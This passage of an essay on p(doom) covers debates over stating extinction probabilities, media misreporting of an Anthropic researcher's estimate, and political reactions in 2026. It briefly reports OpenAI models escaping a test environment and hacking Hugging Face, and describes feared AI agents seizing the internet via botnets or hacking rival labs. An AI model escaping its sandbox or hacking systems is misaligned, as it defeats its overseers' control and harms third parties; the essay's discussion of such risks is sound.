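In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people should drop the term because it signals group membership and is bad rhetoric. Most people find it odd to put a probability on a belief, and most also find it odd to think that AI might kill everyone. King expects people who hear both ideas at once to reject both and to be harder to persuade afterwards. He points out that campaigners convinced the world to worry about climate change and nuclear war without asking everyone to state a subjective probability.

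King would rather get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, by saying things like "60% I'll go to the party tonight". To a general audience, he would say that AI is risky, or that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

One reader replied that this wouldn't avoid the argument for long. An accelerationist will say that every technology is risky and we are still here, and it is hard to answer that without discussing how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. King responded that the accelerationist would then be the one who brought up probability. That may be better tactics, but the safety advocate still needs an answer, and the difference between two risky things, such as aspirin and Russian roulette, is mostly a matter of numbers.

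The same reader made the more important point that nobody debates followers of e/acc on Twitter to convert them, and that the debates are for the people watching. Admitting an error in public is humiliating, but an onlooker can quietly change their mind and later act as if they had always thought so. King agreed that onlookers matter most, but thought overconfident-sounding language would put them off too.

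Nobody in this exchange had evidence about onlookers. The Harvard audience is some evidence against King's view, since its members gave a probability before the talk and many still became more worried. But they had chosen to attend, and King was thinking of people who scroll past an argument and see a stranger claiming to know the probability of doom.

Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts who interviewed Shapira, compares AI debates with the debates about God that he took part in during the 2000s. He started out defending religion and took months to change sides, and no single conversation changed his mind. He thinks the famous atheists' public debates worked as a spectator sport and helped make atheism respectable over time. Religion was already declining in many countries, so it is hard to know how much, if anything, the debates contributed. Shapira told him that people were watching 30,000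 hours of *Doom Debates* a month, but viewing hours don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Shapira has also conceded that arguing about whether the risk is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone put it between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests are outside that range or dispute the idea of giving a probability. That is a good reason to ask for a rough figure, but not to spend long on the exact one.

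In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% began to circulate, Gold's (2026) *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* called for an end to such estimates, for almost the opposite reason to King's. King fears that listeners will dismiss a number because it sounds made up, while Gold fears that they will believe it. Gold thinks they assume that a percentage from a senior Anthropic researcher is an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Both reactions could easily happen, in different listeners, and either would be a response to the percentage without having heard the reasons for it.

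### Pinker declines a duel

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the debates themselves. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to defend his scepticism about AI risk in public, "anywhere, anytime". The challenge included an audience vote, with a bet on the result.

Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he didn't think anyone had learned much from it. He likes bets, but thinks people should bet on checkable predictions, not on which speaker an audience prefers.

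The Harvard figures show how much the choice of audience can matter. If Soares had debated an opponent that evening, and the audience had voted on whether preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, he would have had enough votes to win before the debate began, because 93% already agreed with him. Scoring the debate by how many people each side won over would have favoured his opponent, since Soares had only the remaining 7% to persuade.

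Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it hadn't been his aim. He thought Pinker had written dishonourably about people who worry about AI, and he wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Live debates are good for embarrassing people who have said careless things, and the prospect of embarrassment may make others more careful. But a speaker who expects to be embarrassed has a strong reason not to admit a mistake, so debates are a poor way to change that speaker's mind.

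They carried on in writing. Alexander's letter listed doubts Pinker had expressed about AI progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, alongside what later models could do. In November Pinker replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes most of an hour to read. Hardly anyone would listen to an argument that long at a live event, but readers can look up the quotations and decide whether they are fair.

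## What happens when the number reaches the general public?

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He gave no percentage but wrote that people who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

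Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate the same night. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

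Others soon agreed. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Of these people, only Hubinger gave a percentage.

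By 25 September Coxon's post had 173 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. X counts repeat views, so fewer than 173 million people saw Coxon's post. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told PBS that Coxon's warning got attention because he was quitting the industry and no longer had a stake in it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Geoffrey Hinton had also left his job to speak freely.

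Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more willing to listen. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a recent poll, 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

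The post that people shared didn't contain a p(doom), so the number doesn't explain most of the attention either. But Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and the reply gave newspapers a number to print.

### How the figure changed

Hubinger had given the number as a personal opinion and as a minimum over ten years. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included both the minimum and the period in its headline, but several other outlets left out at least one of these details.

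Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned a lower limit into an estimate by shortening Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, points out that Hubinger once put the existential risk from AI at around 80%. Hubinger may still hold that view, because existential risk covers more than the death of everyone and the older figure may cover a longer period. Unlike "10%", "more than 10%" is compatible with such a view. Maxwell also wrote that the chance applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post.

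Shendruk quoted the post correctly, but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". She probably mixed in Coxon's "end of the decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 3% or 4% by 2030, so her version makes the danger sound roughly three times as great. Axios said all three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger called Coxon correct, so he presumably thinks it could happen by then, but his percentage covers about six more years.

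The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no time frame. It also attaches the percentage to "could", as the Bahraini site GDN Online did. Read literally, this means a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is less alarming than a 10% chance that it does. Hubinger had used "could" in one sentence and given his percentage in the next. A later Axios explainer reduced the figure to a "non-zero chance", a phrase that applies to almost any event.

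Some outlets also misreported whose opinion it was. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* omitted the percentage from its summary and attributed the ten-year warning to what "his company believes". Hubinger had used "we" when describing the possibility, but "I personally" when giving the odds and the deadline. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called him a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon.

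The headlines' worst omissions were Hubinger's other comments and Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which was arguably the bigger news. Hubinger also wrote on X that the risk from existing models was low, and that he was worried about future ones that might improve themselves. GDN Online and Maxwell both reported this, but not in their headlines.

### Does the job title make it an expert estimate?

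Gold fears that people take Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate, and contrasts him with the epidemiologists who advised governments on COVID. The epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks, study populations and draw on well-tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger, who graduated from college in 2019, has nothing comparable to draw on.

Hubinger's age is a poor reason to dismiss his figure, since Hinton has worked on neural networks for about fifty years and gives a similar one. The contrast with epidemiology is a much stronger argument. Shendruk also concludes that readers have to trust the source because there is no method to trust.

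Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, also distrusts AI developers and would treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He recalls that in 2019 Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a language model that looks primitive today, was too dangerous to release. That is a fair reason to discount their later warnings, though people who worried too early about GPT-2 may still be right about more capable models.

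Sharp also gives reasons to think the danger is small. Launching a nuclear missile takes several people, large companies keep backups offline, and a biological weapon that could kill billions would be very hard to make. These objections are more useful than his remarks about the developers' personalities because they address the danger itself. They should reassure anyone who thinks of AI as a tool, but they will be less reassuring to someone who expects AI to be far cleverer than the people guarding the missiles.

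Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and his colleagues could have contradicted him if it had one. But his percentage also depends on how fast the technology advances and how governments respond, and his job gives him no special authority on either.

### Spreading fear

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whose response Gold recommends, thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear like this. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling" in a June article for *The New York Times*, which Wright quotes. Newport thought the harm to people's mental health had arguably outweighed all the benefits of AI. That would be hard to establish, because many people frightened by the headlines were already anxious about AI for other reasons, such as their jobs.

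Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains more specifically that Coxon named no project to shut down or law to pass, and published no documents showing that executives ignored a danger. His post gave her no answer for an arts reporter in her group chat who had asked what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. Forlini expects a warning like that to produce more anxiety than change. Coxon may not have been free to publish internal documents, but he could have named a law he wanted.

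The number understandably frightened people. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

People who were alarmed by Hubinger's number understood him correctly, because he does think AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone within ten years. But they could easily mistake his estimate for a measurement, like an airline's rate of engine failures. The setting also matters. Lina Khan's 15% was higher than Hubinger's minimum, but she gave it as an optimist, while he gave his in support of a man who had just resigned in protest.

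The best reply to these critics is that insiders should disclose what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", then admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, the public has been getting a calmer account than the one insiders give in private. Axios concedes that nobody can validate such warnings, but argues that members of Congress need to know about them, especially since these researchers see unreleased models.

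Gold would be happy for Hubinger to warn people without giving a percentage, but the phrase "could kill all humans" is at least as vague as "unlikely", the word Scott Alexander objected to. Gold also asks researchers to explain how things could go wrong, but GDN Online notes that Hubinger didn't explain how AI might wipe people out.

### Attention to present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks it hardly matters whether the executives are sincere, because talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harms their products already do. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just when Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Shendruk gives examples of what the extinction debate leaves out, including a self-driving car that struck a child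 and swindlers who used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

Extinction took up a great deal of the news that September. If Lichtenberg is right, people listened to Coxon partly because data centres and electricity bills had already turned them against the industry, so anger about present harms helped the extinction warning spread. Only polls from the following months could show whether those harms lost attention afterwards.

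The two kinds of harm also overlap. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. Many people's definitions of doom would include a nuclear war that AI helped to start, so Biddle's example is a better argument for asking what a p(doom) includes than for ignoring it.

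### Was it marketing?

Many people suspected that Hubinger was advertising, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. They reasoned that a machine that might kill everyone must be very powerful, which would appeal to investors. Critics also thought the big companies wanted regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Wright sees some truth in this, because executives use the danger to argue that only they can build superintelligence safely.

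Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered on X the next day that the staff were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Coxon's departure is stronger evidence that he was sincere. As Constantin reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger stayed, so this argument doesn't apply to him, but his post would have been a risky advertisement. The Information thought it might complicate the share sale, and Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the days that followed.

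People were also suspicious because they reasonably wondered why anyone who believed this would go on building AI. Goedecke explains that many researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all its rivals, by hacking the other labs, persuading them to stop or even bombing their data centres. If only one can win, a researcher who hopes to build a safe one has a strong reason to hurry. Researchers' fear of AI then leads them to work on it more, which must look very strange to outsiders.

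Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, gives a similar defence. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that he spent a week at the UN General Assembly in September saying he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was going. He says he invests because of that fear and not for profit, though the share sale could make him billions. He may well be telling the truth, but nobody can check his motives or the 10% figure.

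### "Doom loop"

The first prominent rebuttal from the US government came on 10 September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he blamed a "fear of change" and said that people's fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market could reduce the dangers, with cooperation within the industry and some engagement with government.

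In this reply to Coxon, Michael objected to the mood and to the idea that the danger called for drastic measures, but he didn't dispute Hubinger's percentage or accuse anyone of lying. He didn't say how likely he thinks extinction is, but his confidence in the market implies that he thinks it very unlikely, since a market can't punish a company whose product has killed all its customers.

He also had reasons to dislike Anthropic. He had helped lead talks over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain, and the company sued. This may explain some of his scorn, but it doesn't make him wrong about the danger.

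President Trump went further and called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", a word that implies deliberate deception and so attacks the motive as well as the claim. Mathur reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the Pentagon declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The post attacked a group, and someone could agree with it and still have a p(doom) of 50%. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, criticised Hinton's number.

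Other politicians took the warning seriously without relying on a p(doom) of their own. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for his colleagues.

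Johnston (2026) claims in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that much of the hostility was organised. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. According to Johnston, the accounts that pushed them hardest included the White House, Marc Andreessen's investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups tied to the industry, such as Leading the Future.

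Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation were posting the same arguments at the same time. It doesn't show that anyone coordinated them. The biggest AI story of the year would have produced a burst of angry posts even without coordination, and Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments. He acknowledges that some of the accounts had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups also have plenty of money to spread their message. The lines of attack listed above are about people and policy, not whether 10% is too high.

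Newport wants the companies restrained, but he also makes the most thorough challenge to the premise, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Such an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and then carries it out. Newport worries about agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without human supervision. He says the companies could stop developing them today with almost no loss of revenue.

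Newport rejects Hubinger's reason for alarm, but wants stricter action than Hubinger's employer has taken. He suggests that Congress should step in, and calls a proposed boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI a good start. His view of extinction would have been a misleading guide to his policy views.

### "We must pace the frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay called "We must pace the frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk then said that they wanted to pace AI development too (Ronacher, *P(doom)*, 2026). Altman has never given an exact p(doom) and, according to Wright, says he has never known how to arrive at one.

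Amodei's main example was far more specific than a p(doom). He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By September 2027 it should be much clearer whether he was right.

Hubinger's number doesn't deserve the credit for the essay. Amodei's own figure was already as high as 25%, so a subordinate's "more than 10%" can't have been news to him. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a slower pace. Altman had told Axios on 3 September that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" the week Coxon resigned. The public reaction may have made it easier for the executives to speak, or more awkward to stay silent.

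Amodei argues that America shouldn't slow down on trust alone, because China could end up dominating the world if it secretly broke an agreement. He says any deal must be either fully verifiable or too limited for cheating to be disastrous. Guillaume Verdon also fears cheating, and concludes from it that a pause is hopeless.

Armin Ronacher, a software developer, agreed with Amodei's observations and many of his concerns, but strongly opposed the proposal. He doesn't expect AI to cause extinction. He objects that pacing would let very few American companies decide who may use the technology, with help from METR, an outside evaluator that has close ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. He would rather make the companies release their models for anyone to run, which he thinks would slow the race by itself. Releasing the models would spread power more widely, but nobody could recall a dangerous one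 once thousands of people had copied it.
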